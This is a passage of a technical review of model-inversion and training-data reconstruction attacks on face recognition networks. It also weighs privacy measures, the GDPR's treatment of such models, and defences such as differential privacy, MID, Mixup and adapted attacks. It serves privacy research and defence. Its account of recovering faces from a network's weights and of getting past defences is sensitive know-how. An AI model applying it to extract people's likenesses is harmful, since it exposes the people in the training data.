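Softmax regression, which is among the simplest networks, gave the best faces in 2015. Its weights for each person are a weighted sum of training photographs. Many different sets of photographs have the same sum, so no single photograph could have been recovered from the network without outside information. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Data Reconstruction*, proved a similar result for a network with two linear layers trained to its limit. Its weights determine only one weighted sum of the training images,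 which is not enough to work out the individual images.

"Average" describes the results from other networks less exactly. An attack that uses a face generator returns a sharp face instead of a blend of pixels, but the face still tends to show what the person's photographs have in common. In ArcFace, for example, the final-layer weights for a person are much closer to that person's average template than the template of a typical training photograph is.

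The usual reply is that a recognisable likeness can harm someone whether or not it copies a photograph. People use police sketches to find suspects, for example, though the sketches don't copy photographs. If a clinic trains a network to recognise its patients at the door, anyone who recovers a patient's face and recognises it learns that the person attends the clinic. In the 2015 line-ups, workers matched reconstructions to photographs that the network had never trained on, as an attacker with pictures from social media would need to do.

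The reply is right about the harm, but it does not show that the attack recovers training photographs. The face experiments have shown that a network can reveal a person's appearance, which is often harmful even without the original photograph.

### When learning about someone is not a leak

The second objection is that drawing a conclusion from a general pattern does not violate anyone's privacy. Frank McSherry, one of the inventors of differential privacy, made this argument about model inversion in his 2016 essay "Statistical inference considered harmful", which Shokri and colleagues cite for its analysis of the warfarin attack. Genes and dose are linked in every patient, so leaving one patient's record out of the study would not protect that patient.

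Bun, Desfontaines and colleagues (2021) use smoking to make the same point in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation*. Medical studies have shown that smoking causes cancer, so anyone who learns that a 40-year-old Mr S smokes can conclude that he has a raised risk. The studies did not violate his privacy, since researchers found the link before he was born. The ten signatories were defending the US Census Bureau's use of differential privacy. Other researchers had used the protected census data to predict people's ethnicity from their names and addresses, and took the accuracy of the predictions as a sign of weak protection.

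Shokri and colleagues call this effect on people outside the data "spooky action at a distance". They also explain that no useful model can meet a stricter standard, which would require it to reveal nothing about a person that was not already known without the model.

The objection works well for warfarin but less well for faces. The smoking study produced a rule about all smokers, which somebody can apply to Mr S only if they already know that he smokes. No general rule connects Mr S's name to the shape of his nose. A network can have an output for him only if its training set included photographs labelled as him, and without them nobody could recover his face from the weights. The network learns a pattern common to his photographs, but that pattern concerns only him.

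### Two ways to measure a leak

Two of the three people behind the 2015 attack, Matthew Fredrikson and Somesh Jha, later helped to write formal definitions of what such attacks reveal. Wu, Fredrikson and colleagues (2016), in *A Methodology for Formalizing Model-Inversion Attacks*, compare two worlds. In both, someone draws a record from the training set, gives the attacker some background information and asks for a hidden fact about the record. The attacker has the model in one world but not in the other. The measure is

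$$\left|\Pr[\text{correct with the model}] - \Pr[\text{correct without the model}]\right|$$

Jia and colleagues compared GMI with a generator that did not use the target network. GMI did much better, even allowing for the flaws of the evaluation classifier.

This measure cannot resolve McSherry's objection, because a model that had learned only a general truth would also score well. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their definition does not cover a related case, in which another organisation collects similar data, trains its own model and uses it to infer the same facts about the people in the first training set. They say that what counts as a breach depends heavily on the context.

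Yeom, Fredrikson and Jha (2017), in *The Unintended Consequences of Overfitting*, let the attacker have the model every time and change the record instead. A coin toss decides whether the record comes from the training set or from the general population. The advantage is

$$\Pr[\text{correct} \mid \text{training record}] - \Pr[\text{correct} \mid \text{population record}]$$

A pattern that holds for everyone helps the attacker equally with training records and other records, so it cancels out, leaving only what the model reveals about its training records in particular. Yeom and colleagues considered comparing the attacker with someone who doesn't have the model, but rejected this for their analysis because a better model would then seem to leak more even if it had learned only general patterns.

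The warfarin results show how much the choice of measure matters. The attack gained up to 22 points by Wu and colleagues' measure, but it was only about 4 per cent more accurate on patients in the training data than on others, so most of the apparent leak was inference that also worked on patients outside the training data.

Under Yeom and colleagues' definition, an attacker could raise the score by deliberately answering badly whenever a record seems to come from outside the training set. Yeom and colleagues accept this because an attacker who can tell training records from other records has already found a leak.

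### A new photograph of the same person

Applying this test to faces requires a definition of a comparable non-member, which could be another person from the same population. A network that returns names has no output for such a person, so the attack cannot target them, and any recognisable face it does recover counts as a leak about somebody in the training set.

Networks that return templates allow a fairer comparison between people in the training set and people outside it, because they can process anyone's photograph. In Razzhigaev and colleagues' 2020 test on ArcFace, the attack did no better on the first group than on the second, so its advantage by Yeom and colleagues' measure was about zero.

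The other possibility is a new photograph of a person the network already knows. This is the right comparison for the claim that the attack recovers training *photographs*. If x̂ is the reconstruction and r is the distance at which two images count as a match, Yeom and colleagues' measure becomes

$$\Pr[\lVert \hat{x} - x \rVert \le r \mid x \text{ is a training photograph}] - \Pr[\lVert \hat{x} - x \rVert \le r \mid x \text{ is a new one}]$$

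where both photographs show the target person. A reconstruction that captures only the person's general appearance will be equally close to both and score zero.

A plain average of the training photographs would score slightly above zero. Suppose a person's photographs vary independently around their true average appearance, with variance σ², and the reconstruction is the exact average of n of them. Its expected squared distance is

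$$\sigma^2\left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right) \text{ from a training photograph and } \sigma^2\left(1 + \frac{1}{n}\right) \text{ from a new one}$$

because each training photograph has pulled the average towards itself. With the seven training photographs per person used in 2015, a new photograph would typically be 15 per cent farther away. With 30 per person, as in Jia and colleagues' experiment, it would be about 3 per cent farther. So an average can still leak a little about which photographs went into it, but the leak shrinks as the number of photographs grows. Real reconstructions also contain noise, which would make the difference harder to detect.

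The 2015 study could not show whether its results were closer to the training photographs than to other photographs of the same person, because its line-ups never included the training photographs. Attack accuracy cannot show this either, because the evaluation classifier only identifies the person. The usual feature distance is also insufficient because it is measured only to the private training photographs. Researchers could easily set aside some photographs of each person before training and measure the distance to those as well. Both sets should come from the same occasions, because otherwise a difference such as a new haircut would look like evidence of a leak.

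The error rates of the 2015 networks suggest the likely answer. Yeom and colleagues analyse a simple membership attack that classifies a photograph as training data if the network identifies the person correctly. They prove that the attack's advantage equals the gap between the network's error rates on new and training data. Softmax regression got 7.5 per cent of new photographs wrong, so the advantage is at most about 7.5 percentage points. For the other two networks, it is at most 4.2 and 3.3 points.

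A cleverer attack could learn more than these figures show. Yeom and colleagues also describe a training procedure that deliberately hides exact membership information in a network and reduces accuracy by 1 to 5 per cent. A small gap in error rates therefore does not guarantee privacy.

### Solving for the photographs behind the weights

Haim and colleagues' method does recover individual training images. It searches for a whole training set that would explain the network's weights, whereas inversion searches for an input that produces a certain output.

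The idea is easiest to see in a network trained with weight decay, which adds a penalty on large weights. Let θ be the list of all the weights, Φ(θ; x_i) the network's output for training image i, ℓ_i the error on that image and μ the strength of the penalty. Training minimises

$$\sum_i \ell_i + \frac{\mu}{2}\lVert \theta \rVert^2$$

When training has settled, the gradient of this sum is zero, which means that

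$$\theta = \sum_i \lambda_i\, \nabla_\theta \Phi(\theta; x_i), \qquad \lambda_i = -\frac{1}{\mu}\frac{\partial \ell_i}{\partial \Phi}$$

Each image contributes the gradient of the output with respect to the weights, multiplied by a number that is larger if the network's error on that image is still high. In a network with one linear layer, that gradient is the image itself, so the formula gives a sum of training photographs. In a network with hidden layers, the gradient depends on the image in a more complicated way, which can make it possible to separate the images.

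Buzaglo and colleagues derived this version. The 2022 method relies on a theorem about networks trained without weight decay. The theorem leads to nearly the same equation but requires stricter conditions. The network must be homogeneous, meaning that multiplying all its weights by a constant multiplies its outputs by a power of that constant. Networks that replace negative numbers with zero are generally homogeneous if they have no shortcuts between layers and no biases after the first layer. The network must also classify every training image correctly, and training must then continue, in theory forever and in infinitely small steps. The weights then depend only on images at the margin, which are those closest to the boundary between the classes.

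The attacker starts with random images and random values of λ, at least twice as many as the suspected number of training images. Gradient descent then changes all of them together to minimise

$$\Big\lVert \theta - \sum_i \lambda_i\, y_i\, \nabla_\theta \Phi(\theta; x_i) \Big\rVert^2$$

where y_i is +1 or −1 depending on the class. Further terms penalise negative values of λ and pixel values outside the normal range. The attacker needs no training photographs, no face generator and no exact count of the training images.

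Haim and colleagues first tried this on 20 points on a circle and recovered all 20, while ordinary inversion of the same network found seven. They then trained networks with two hidden layers of 1,000 units on 500 small images, which were either photographs of animals and vehicles or handwritten digits. The method recovered dozens of images that closely matched individual training images, with some noise, while inversion gave blurry or noisy pictures of the classes. The comparison put inversion at a disadvantage, because a class containing different kinds of animal has no recognisable average.

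| Work | Network | Training images | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haim and colleagues | Three fully connected layers, two classes | 500 | Dozens of close matches |
| Buzaglo and colleagues | Three fully connected layers, ten classes | 500 | 101 good matches, against 40 with two classes |
| Buzaglo and colleagues | A wider network | 5,000 | Some matches, of lower quality |
| Oz and colleagues | A small classifier on top of a large pretrained network | 100 | Many images similar to training images |

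Buzaglo and colleagues explain that more classes put more images near a boundary between classes, where they influence the weights. This is a concern for face networks, which have one class per person and often few photographs of each. Weight decay, which is common in practice, also made the attack work on networks with ordinary starting weights and on one small convolutional network. However, the ten-class network classified only 32 per cent of new images correctly, which is too inaccurate for practical use.

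Oz, Yehudai and colleagues (2024), in *Reconstructing Training Data From Real-World Models Trained with Transfer Learning*, attacked more useful classifiers, most of which were over 95 per cent accurate on two-class tasks. A large public network turned each photograph of food or wildlife into 768 numbers, and a small private classifier learned from those numbers. The attack recovered the numbers from the classifier's weights, then searched for images that would produce them. A company could similarly build a staff recogniser by training a small classifier on templates from a public face network. An attacker might then recover templates of individual enrolment photographs and invert them. Oz and colleagues did not test faces, but their method fits such a staff recogniser better than a large network trained from scratch.

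### The limits of the weight equations

The attack produces many more candidates than there are training images. Haim and colleagues ran it 100 times on each network, which gave 100,000 candidates for 500 images. They then picked out the best by comparing them with the training set, which a real attacker could not do. Oz and colleagues suggest grouping similar candidates from different runs, reasoning that a real training image should turn up repeatedly. *ImpMIA* (2025) instead starts with a pool of real photographs and checks which ones best satisfy the equations, which turns the method into a membership test for individual photographs.

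The size of the network also limits what can be recovered. Each weight gives one equation, and each pixel value of each training image is an unknown. *Efficient Techniques for Data Reconstruction, with Finite-Width Recovery Guarantees* (2026) treats having more equations than unknowns as the theoretical basis of the attack. Haim and colleagues' networks for colour photographs had about 4.1 million weights for 1.5 million unknown pixel values. VGG-Face has about 145 million weights, including its output layer, but a single photograph of each of its 2,622 celebrities would contain about 395 million pixel values. In general, the weights alone cannot determine that many unknowns, and the network needed many more photographs than that to learn to recognise people.

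A face generator could reduce the number of unknowns to about 500 per photograph. The attacker would then find the closest faces the generator can make, which might be likenesses rather than copies.

Having enough equations does not guarantee a unique answer either. Shen and colleagues prove that the equations can identify individual images if each hidden unit raises its input to the third power or higher, but their condition requires a very wide network, with at least 53 million hidden units for third powers and images the size of the AT&T photographs. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so smaller networks may also leak, as the experiments show.

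Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues (2025), in *No Prior, No Leakage*, show how false solutions arise. If two training images have the same label and activate the same hidden units, an attacker can replace them with a single blend,

$$x_{\text{blend}} = \alpha x_1 + (1-\alpha)\,x_2$$

with α between 0 and 1, and the equations still hold exactly. Two similar photographs of one person are obvious candidates for such a blend, so even this method could return an average. An attacker can also split one image into two different ones. For a network with two layers whose training images do not fill the whole space of possible images, Refael and colleagues prove that false training sets can be arbitrarily far from the real one. Face photographs will almost always meet that condition, since 280 of them cannot fill a space of 10,304 dimensions.

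Knowing the normal range of pixel values rules out many of these false sets. Refael and colleagues found that reconstructions got worse as the attacker's starting images reflected less knowledge of that range. They also conclude that longer training makes a network harder to attack, whereas Haim and colleagues got better reconstructions after longer training. Both may be true, because the first result is about how many false solutions exist and the second is about what one search found.

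*Which Optimizer Leaks Most?* (2026) reports that the optimiser used in training, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates, also affects how much this kind of attack recovers, but that choosing a particular optimiser does not formally guarantee privacy. *ImpMIA* describes the reconstruction attacks as limited to simple models and at most a few thousand training images. The experiments in the table used objects, digits, food and wildlife, so they do not show how well the method would work on faces.

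### Whether an invertible network holds personal data

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. A recognisable likeness attached to a name seems to fit that description, even if it is an average rather than a copy of a training photograph.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, concluded in Opinion 28/2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract personal data about people in the training set from it, or obtain such data by querying it, using any means that the developer or someone else is reasonably likely to use. Regulators have to judge this case by case, and the opinion includes model inversion among the attacks that developers should test.

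A published network with one output per named person would have difficulty passing, because an attacker can download the weights and a suitable face generator, and the search takes minutes. A regulator would still have to decide how to measure the attack's success, since the standard classifier and Gemini can give very different results for the same images. Even the 28 per cent of Plug & Play images that Gemini classed as matches is hard to call insignificant, unless most of those matches are errors.

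A network that returns templates is easier to defend as anonymous if the developer has deleted the final training layer. That defence would apply to the network's training set but not to a company's database of enrolled templates, which exists to identify people.

The UK Information Commissioner's guidance on AI treats model inversion as a security risk and gives face reconstruction as an example. It distinguishes models that contain training records by design, such as some support vector machines, from those that reveal personal data only under attack. The facial recognition networks targeted here are of the second kind, so their owners need to assess how practical the attack is.

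The European Commission has proposed tying the GDPR's definition of anonymised data more closely to whether the organisation holding the data can identify the person, a change that the privacy blogger Ted opposes in *Ted is writing things*. A contractor with a network whose outputs are labelled only by staff number might then argue that the weights are not personal data in its hands, while the employer could not, because it has the staff list. The contractor's argument would be weaker if the contractor could recover the faces and look them up online.

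## Defences and what they do to the gradient

The owner of a face network can try to stop inversion by hiding part of its output or by training it differently. Hiding output works only while the weights stay secret. Training the network differently changes the weights, so it could also protect a network that anyone can download.

### Rounding the confidences

In 2015, Fredrikson and colleagues tested one of the simplest defences, rounding the confidences before returning them. They attacked softmax regression without its weights, estimating the gradient from small changes in confidence. With confidences rounded to the nearest 0.05, the attack no longer produced a recognisable face. At 0.1, the image stayed empty because the search never started. With 40 people, a blank image gives each person a confidence of about 0.025, which rounds to 0. Changing one pixel slightly leaves it at 0, so every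 entry in the estimated gradient is 0.

Rounding the network's outputs does not protect against an attacker who holds the weights, because they can run the network on their own computer and read the exact logits before they are rounded. Fredrikson and colleagues saw no obvious way to degrade the gradient for such an attacker without making the network less useful. They also left open whether a black-box attacker could adapt to rounding.

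Later attacks work with much coarser outputs. *Robust Privacy* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested one such attack, by Kahla and colleagues, on a network that could identify 1,000 people and returned only a name, without a confidence score. The attacker makes small changes to the current image, notes which ones change the name, and uses the results to choose which direction to adjust the image in. A second classifier recognised the target person in 73 per cent of cases.

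Jin and colleagues' defence adds random noise to many copies of each submitted image and returns the name the network gives most often. Small changes to the image then rarely change the answer, so the attacker learns little from them. The defence cut the attack's success rate to 21 per cent and lowered the network's accuracy from 100 to 98.4 per cent. But an attacker who has the weights can run the network without this defence, just as they can run it without rounding.

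### Why differential privacy can leave a face exposed

Differential privacy is the best-known formal defence, and *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) still lists it as the dominant way to protect a network from inversion during training. It limits how much a single record can affect the result. Let D and D′ be two training sets that differ in one photograph, M the training procedure and R any set of possible networks. Then

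$$\Pr[M(D) \in R] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, \Pr[M(D') \in R] + \delta$$

where a small ε means strong privacy and δ is a small allowance for failure. To achieve this, the training program limits the length of each photograph's gradient and adds enough random noise to hide any one of them.

A person usually has many photographs in the training set. Thirty photographs of one person change the weights in similar directions, so noise that hides the effect of one photograph does not hide their combined effect. Under differential privacy with ε = 1, ignoring δ, removing one photograph can change the probability of any training outcome by a factor of at most 2.7. For 30 photographs, the limit is e³⁰, or about 10 trillion, which gives no useful protection.

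Wang, Zhang and Jia (2020) make a more general version of this argument in *Improving Robustness to Model Inversion Attacks via Mutual Information Regularization*. They argue that a defence needs to protect everything the person's photographs have in common, including those that were never in the training set.

An owner could apply differential privacy with all of a person's photographs counted as one record, but this would make a network with one output per named person useless. If a network with 1,000 names to choose from were trained without someone's photographs, it would name that person correctly about 0.1 per cent of the time, by chance. With ε = 1, including the photographs could raise this to at most about 0.3 per cent. A network that returns templates does not have this problem, because it never needs to learn any particular person's name.

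The experimental evidence is mixed, and most of it is weak. Jia and colleagues could not train a useful face network with differential privacy, so they used handwritten digits instead. Even at ε = 0.1, their attack did better than a generator that did not use the network, and strengthening the privacy from ε = 1 to 0.1 sometimes improved the attack. They suggest that a network prevented from learning individual images may learn the general features of a class better. In *GAMIN* (2019), a black-box attack on a digit network also worked at ε = 2.9. Neither test shows what would happen to a face, because a recovered digit contains no information about any one person.

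*Recent Advances of Differential Privacy in Centralized Deep Learning* (2023) describes a study on faces in which even ε = 8 gave some protection. Jin and colleagues trained a face network with noise and ran the name-only attack on it. The attack's success rate fell from 73 to 44 per cent, with the network's accuracy at 97.3 per cent. Lowering the success rate to 17 per cent reduced accuracy to 61.7 per cent.

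The paper's values of ε ranged from about 3 million to 115 million. The formal guarantee is meaningless at values that large, so any protection came from the noise disrupting the attack in practice, or possibly from replacing the network's normalisation layers, which this training required. The paper does not report an attack on the altered network without noise, which would have helped separate the two effects.

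### Limiting what the network learns about its input

Most recent defences aim only to make known attacks fail and offer no guarantee. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* tested several of them with the Plug & Play attack on ResNet-152 networks trained on FaceScrub. The undefended network identified 95.8 per cent of new photographs correctly, and the attack succeeded 88 per cent of the time. The results below come from that comparison unless otherwise noted.

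Wang and colleagues' defence, MID, adds a penalty to the training loss:

$$\text{cross-entropy} + \lambda\, I(X; \hat{Y})$$

I(X; Ŷ) is the mutual information between the photograph and the network's output, which measures how much the output reveals about the photograph. Nobody can calculate this exactly for a large network, so MID makes one hidden layer random. Each number in that layer becomes a random draw with mean μ and variance σ², and, as *Rank Matters* (2024) sets out, the network pays a penalty of

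$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - 1 - \log \sigma^2\right)$$

for each one. The penalty is zero when μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every photograph, because the number is then pure noise. Any detail that the layer passes on costs something. MID cut attack accuracy to 39 per cent and lowered the network's own accuracy by less than a point.

BiDO penalises dependence between the photograph and the hidden layers and rewards dependence between those layers and the correct name. It measures dependence with HSIC, which is near zero when two quantities are unrelated. With this defence, attack accuracy fell only to 78 per cent.

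The evidence is against the idea behind both defences, that a network holding less information about its input has less to leak. BiDO did not lower HSIC in these tests. At the first layer measured, HSIC was 73.7 with the defence and 71.7 without. When the researchers changed BiDO's settings so that HSIC at that layer fell to 2.2, attack accuracy rose slightly, to 81.5 per cent, though HSIC at the last layer hardly moved, so information could still have got through there. They also trained networks on photographs with more than 97 per cent of the pixels deleted, and found no significant gain in privacy. The attack could not recover faces from the network in the earlier experiment with shuffled names, even though that network had memorised its training photographs almost perfectly.

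Mutual information is also the wrong measure for this attacker, who chooses the output and can try as many images as they like, rather than starting from the output for a private photograph. A network that returns only the correct name for 1,000 equally common people reveals about 10 bits of information per photograph, the minimum for a perfect recogniser. Jin and colleagues' attacker received only names and still succeeded 73 per cent of the time.

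### Freezing, erasing and misleading

TL-DMI takes a network pretrained on public images and retrains only its later layers on the private faces. According to *Rank Matters*, the reasoning is that the early layers matter more for inversion and the later layers matter more for telling people apart. Attack accuracy fell to 19 per cent, and the network's accuracy fell to 91.1 per cent.

Random erasing, or MIDRE, blanks out part of each training photograph, so the network rarely trains on a whole face. In tests by Zhang and colleagues on the same network design and dataset, the defence lowered attack accuracy from 86 to 23 per cent and the network's accuracy from 96.4 to 90.6 per cent.

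Negative label smoothing, which Struppek and colleagues proposed after their attack, sets the target confidence slightly above 1 for the right person and slightly below 0 for everyone else, instead of the usual 1 and 0. No confidence can exceed 1, so the gradient never reaches zero. Training keeps pushing the right logit up and the others down, and the finished network makes extremely confident predictions. With this defence, the attack succeeded only 16 per cent of the time, and the network's accuracy fell by about five points.

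RoLSS works on the route that the gradient takes. ResNets have skip connections, which add a block's input h to its output, so that the block returns h + F(h). If δ is the gradient arriving from the later layers and J is the Jacobian of F, the gradient that leaves the block on the way back to the image is

$$\delta + J^{\top}\delta$$

The skip connection passes the first term through unchanged. RoLSS removes this connection in the network's last stage, which leaves only the second term. Attack accuracy fell to 47 per cent and the network's accuracy to 88.6 per cent. Smith and colleagues found a much larger loss of network accuracy on CelebA, where the undefended network was right 84.5 per cent of the time and the one with RoLSS 53.7 per cent.

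Trap-MID trains the network to assign any image containing a certain hidden pattern to a certain person, with a different pattern for each person. The pattern acts as a decoy: a search for that person's face should find it first, because adding the pattern raises the confidence more easily than drawing the right face. With this defence, attack accuracy was 40 per cent.

These figures depend heavily on how each team sets up and trains the defence. Zhang and colleagues got 70 per cent for Trap-MID and 49 per cent for BiDO, while the other team got 40 and 78 per cent. A 20-point gap between two defences in different papers is therefore little evidence that one is better.

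### Networks that are sure about strangers

Zhang and colleagues suggest that some of these defences work because they produce "false certainty", meaning high confidence on photographs of people outside the training set. They showed the networks such photographs and recorded the highest confidence for each one, regardless of which name received it. The average was 0.42 for the undefended network, 0.60 for BiDO, 0.88 for random erasing and 0.90 for negative label smoothing.

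Because the search starts from strangers' faces, false certainty makes it stop early, far from the right face.

Zhang and colleagues trained eight versions of each defence at different strengths but with similar accuracy. The versions that were more certain about strangers had lower attack accuracy, with correlations of −0.96 for BiDO, −0.94 for random erasing and −0.91 for negative label smoothing. A stronger defence could raise false certainty and lower attack accuracy for separate reasons, however, so they also changed the certainty directly. They divided all the logits by a number T, called the temperature, before the softmax step:

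$$P_c = \frac{\exp(S_c/T)}{\sum_j \exp(S_j/T)}$$

A temperature above 1 brings the confidences closer together without changing which name comes first. As the temperature rose from 4 to 35 on defended networks, average confidence about strangers fell from 0.90 to 0.37 and attack accuracy rose from 29 to 84 per cent. (The paper's introduction gives the starting accuracy as 24 per cent.) On an undefended network, a temperature below 1 lowered attack accuracy from 90 to 56 per cent.

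How the temperature did this is less clear. The Plug & Play loss divides the logits by the sum of their absolute values, so dividing them all by 35 beforehand does not change the loss. If Zhang and colleagues kept that loss, as they did in their main comparison, the temperature can only have acted when the attacker picks faces by confidence, at the start and end of the attack. If the network is nearly certain about thousands of strangers, the attacker has no good way to choose among them. That problem would have little to do with fading gradients.

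An attacker who has the weights can set the temperature to any value, so the test that was meant to explain the defences also shows an easy way around them.

False certainty does not fully explain even BiDO's effect on attack accuracy. An improved version, BiDO+, also trains on strangers' faces to keep the network's confidence on them low. This reduced average confidence on strangers from 0.60 to 0.22, but attack accuracy rose only from 49 to 52 per cent. In the same tests, TL-DMI lowered attack accuracy to 26 per cent, although its average confidence on strangers was 0.48, close to that of the undefended network.

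The certainty is a problem for any system that must reject strangers. If the threshold is set to accept 95 per cent of photographs of known people, the undefended network would also accept 19 per cent of strangers, compared with 23 per cent under BiDO, 28 per cent under random erasing and 98 per cent under negative label smoothing. The first two increases are modest. The last is disastrous at this threshold, but a stricter one would help a lot. When Zhang and colleagues compared a random known face with a random stranger's, the network with negative label smoothing gave the known face a higher confidence score 94 per cent of the time, about as often as the undefended network.

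### Mixup

Zhang and colleagues then looked for protection without false certainty and found it in Mixup, a common training method that blends pairs of photographs and their labels:

$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j$$

Mixup trains the network on blended faces. For a blend of 70 per cent Simon and 30 per cent Peter, the correct output is a confidence of 0.7 for Simon and 0.3 for Peter. On the FaceScrub network, Mixup cut attack accuracy from 85.93 to 10.93 per cent, while the network's own accuracy fell from 96.4 to 94.6 per cent. The network's average confidence on strangers' faces also fell, from 0.42 to 0.27. Across two datasets, two network designs and two attacks, Mixup had the lowest attack accuracy in seven of the eight combinations.

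Blending the photographs seems to be essential. Ordinary label smoothing also softens the training labels but leaves the photographs unchanged, and attack accuracy with it was 86 per cent, the same as with no defence.

Zhang and colleagues ran both attacks with their original settings and did not adapt them to Mixup. They found that the gradients were smaller during the search and that the search ended farther from the target person. This could mean that the network holds less information about the person's face, or only that this search works badly with small gradients.

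### Attacks adapted to the defence

Smith and colleagues tested this possibility for a range of defences. They kept the trained networks and the face generator fixed and changed only how the attacker searches. The table gives their results for ResNet-152 on FaceScrub. The last column shows the highest attack accuracy among the standard attack and two adapted ones.

| Training | Network's accuracy | Standard attack | Strongest attack |
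|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 94.3% | 82.3% | 96.9% |
| Mixup | 97.1% | 48.8% | 90.6% |
| BiDO | 92.0% | 75.4% | 87.6% |
| Trap-MID | 92.6% | 40.1% | 87.3% |
| Random erasing | 94.1% | 45.6% | 70.4% |
| Negative label smoothing | 91.1% | 10.5% | 69.2% |
| RoLSS | 88.6% | 47.4% | 63.1% |
| MID | 95.0% | 39.1% | 59.0% |
| TL-DMI | 89.1% | 15.1% | 45.9% |

Negative label smoothing looked like the best defence here under the standard attack, but attack accuracy against it rose more than sixfold under a different attack. Under that attack, the network defended with Trap-MID leaked more than the undefended network had under the standard one. Both defended networks had kept the information about the faces, and the standard attack had failed to extract it.

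The undefended network's score also rose, so the fair comparison is within the last column. There, TL-DMI still cut attack accuracy by about half, and MID cut it by about 40 per cent. These two defences also had the lowest scores when Smith and colleagues used their adversarially trained evaluation classifier, so the result does not depend on the choice of classifier.

Adapting the attack did not always help. On CelebA, the figure for negative label smoothing rose only from 34.0 to 35.9 per cent. Smith and colleagues also made the same changes to Qiu and colleagues' attack. The changes helped a great deal against negative label smoothing (from 9 to 53 per cent) and slightly against two versions of RoLSS, but the original settings were at least as good in every other case. An attacker has to fit the search to the attack as well as to the defence, and stronger combinations may remain untried.

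Some researchers had tested their own defences against adapted attacks. Struppek and colleagues varied several parts of the attack on negative label smoothing, but missed the combination that worked. The Trap-MID paper tested attackers who knew about the decoys, and the random erasing paper tested one who knew which parts of the image were erased. A defence can pass tests like these and still fail against a new attack, so even the last column of the table gives only a lower limit on how much the networks leak.

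The two teams mixed the photographs very differently, so their results for Mixup do not directly contradict each other. Mixup draws λ at random, and a setting controls how often the blend is close to half and half. With Smith and colleagues' setting, one photograph makes up more than 90 per cent of the blend nearly half the time. With Zhang and colleagues' setting, this happens only about 3 per cent of the time, so almost every training image is a real mixture of two faces. Stronger mixing may protect better, which would explain why the standard attack got 49 per cent on Smith and colleagues' network and 10.93 per cent on Zhang and colleagues'. Neither team ran an adapted attack on a strongly mixed network, so the lower figure shows only that the standard attack fails.

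### Privacy and resistance to adversarial examples

*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* proposes another reason why defences such as MID and TL-DMI work: they push the network to rely on patterns that people cannot see. A search for the target person then fills the image with those patterns and leaves the visible face wrong. But tiny changes to an image can alter the patterns, so the network is also easy to fool with adversarial examples. On this account, a defence improves privacy by making the network less robust. This is consistent with the earlier finding that pixel search recovers clearer pictures from adversarially trained networks.

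To test the idea, the researchers deliberately trained a network to be fragile. Their method, anti-adversarial training, minimises

$$\ell(f(x), y) + \ell(f(x + \delta_r), r)$$

where ℓ is the cross-entropy, f the network, y the right person, r a random other person and δ_r a tiny alteration that makes the photograph look more like r to the network. The first term teaches the network to recognise people, and the second teaches it to be fooled. Attack accuracy fell from 84 to 6.5 per cent. Smith and colleagues' adapted attacks did no better than the standard one against such a network on FaceScrub, and it recognised unaltered photographs almost as well as the undefended network did. With alterations of up to a four-hundredth of a brightness level, though, its accuracy fell to 12 per cent.

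The robustness that these defences give up may matter less than it seems. An ordinary image file stores brightness in whole levels, so it cannot hold an alteration smaller than one level. The undefended network was not robust in any practical sense either, since alterations of about two-thirds of a level cut its accuracy to 5 per cent. Much of the lost robustness is therefore to changes too small for an image file to store, and it is useful mainly as a sign of which features a network uses.

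Both teams used an equation to predict attack accuracy from robustness:

$$\log\frac{\mu}{1-\mu} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 A_0 + \beta_2 A_{0.0025} + \beta_3 A_{0.0005} + \beta_4 A_{0.00001}$$

Here μ is the predicted attack accuracy, A_0 is the network's accuracy on unaltered photographs, and the other A terms are its accuracy when an adversary may change every pixel by up to the amount shown (on a scale where white is 1). The original fit was close for undefended networks and those with MID, BiDO or TL-DMI, with a pseudo-R² of 0.952. Smith and colleagues then applied the equation to 32 other networks, which used the remaining defences, Mixup or adversarial training.

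| Equation | Attack | Evaluation classifier | Pseudo-R² on the 32 networks | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As first published | Standard | Standard | 0.317 | 34 points |
| Refitted | Standard | Standard | 0.598 | 28 points |
| Refitted | Strongest of three | Standard | 0.655 | 21 points |
| Refitted | Standard | Adversarially trained | 0.701 | 16 points |
| Refitted | Strongest of three | Adversarially trained | 0.740 | 16 points |

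Smith and colleagues conclude that the relationship is general and that weak attacks and a biased evaluation classifier had hidden it. The table supports this only in part, because about two-thirds of the rise from 0.317 to 0.740 came from refitting the equation on their own 16 networks with the original kinds of training. The better attacks and the second classifier account for the rest. An equation with five coefficients is also easy to overfit to 16 networks.

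Robustness is a useful warning sign, but an owner cannot use it to work out how much a particular network leaks. In the paper's own tests, TL-DMI and Trap-MID are about equally fragile on FaceScrub. Both drop to zero accuracy at alterations of 0.0005 and keep about 85 per cent at 0.00001. Yet under the strongest attack, one leaks 46 per cent and the other 87 per cent.

Mixup is the most promising candidate for avoiding the trade-off. At alterations of 0.0005, Zhang and colleagues found that it lost 0.12 to 0.28 points of robust accuracy for each point by which it lowered attack accuracy, compared with 1.30 to 1.78 for anti-adversarial training. But this ratio depends on the attack. Smith and colleagues' network, which used weaker mixing, lost 6.4 points of robust accuracy. Its attack accuracy was 33.5 points below the undefended network's under the standard attack, a ratio of 0.19, but only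 6.3 points below under the strongest attack, a ratio of about 1. The most useful next test for either team would be whether strong mixing keeps its advantage under stronger attacks.
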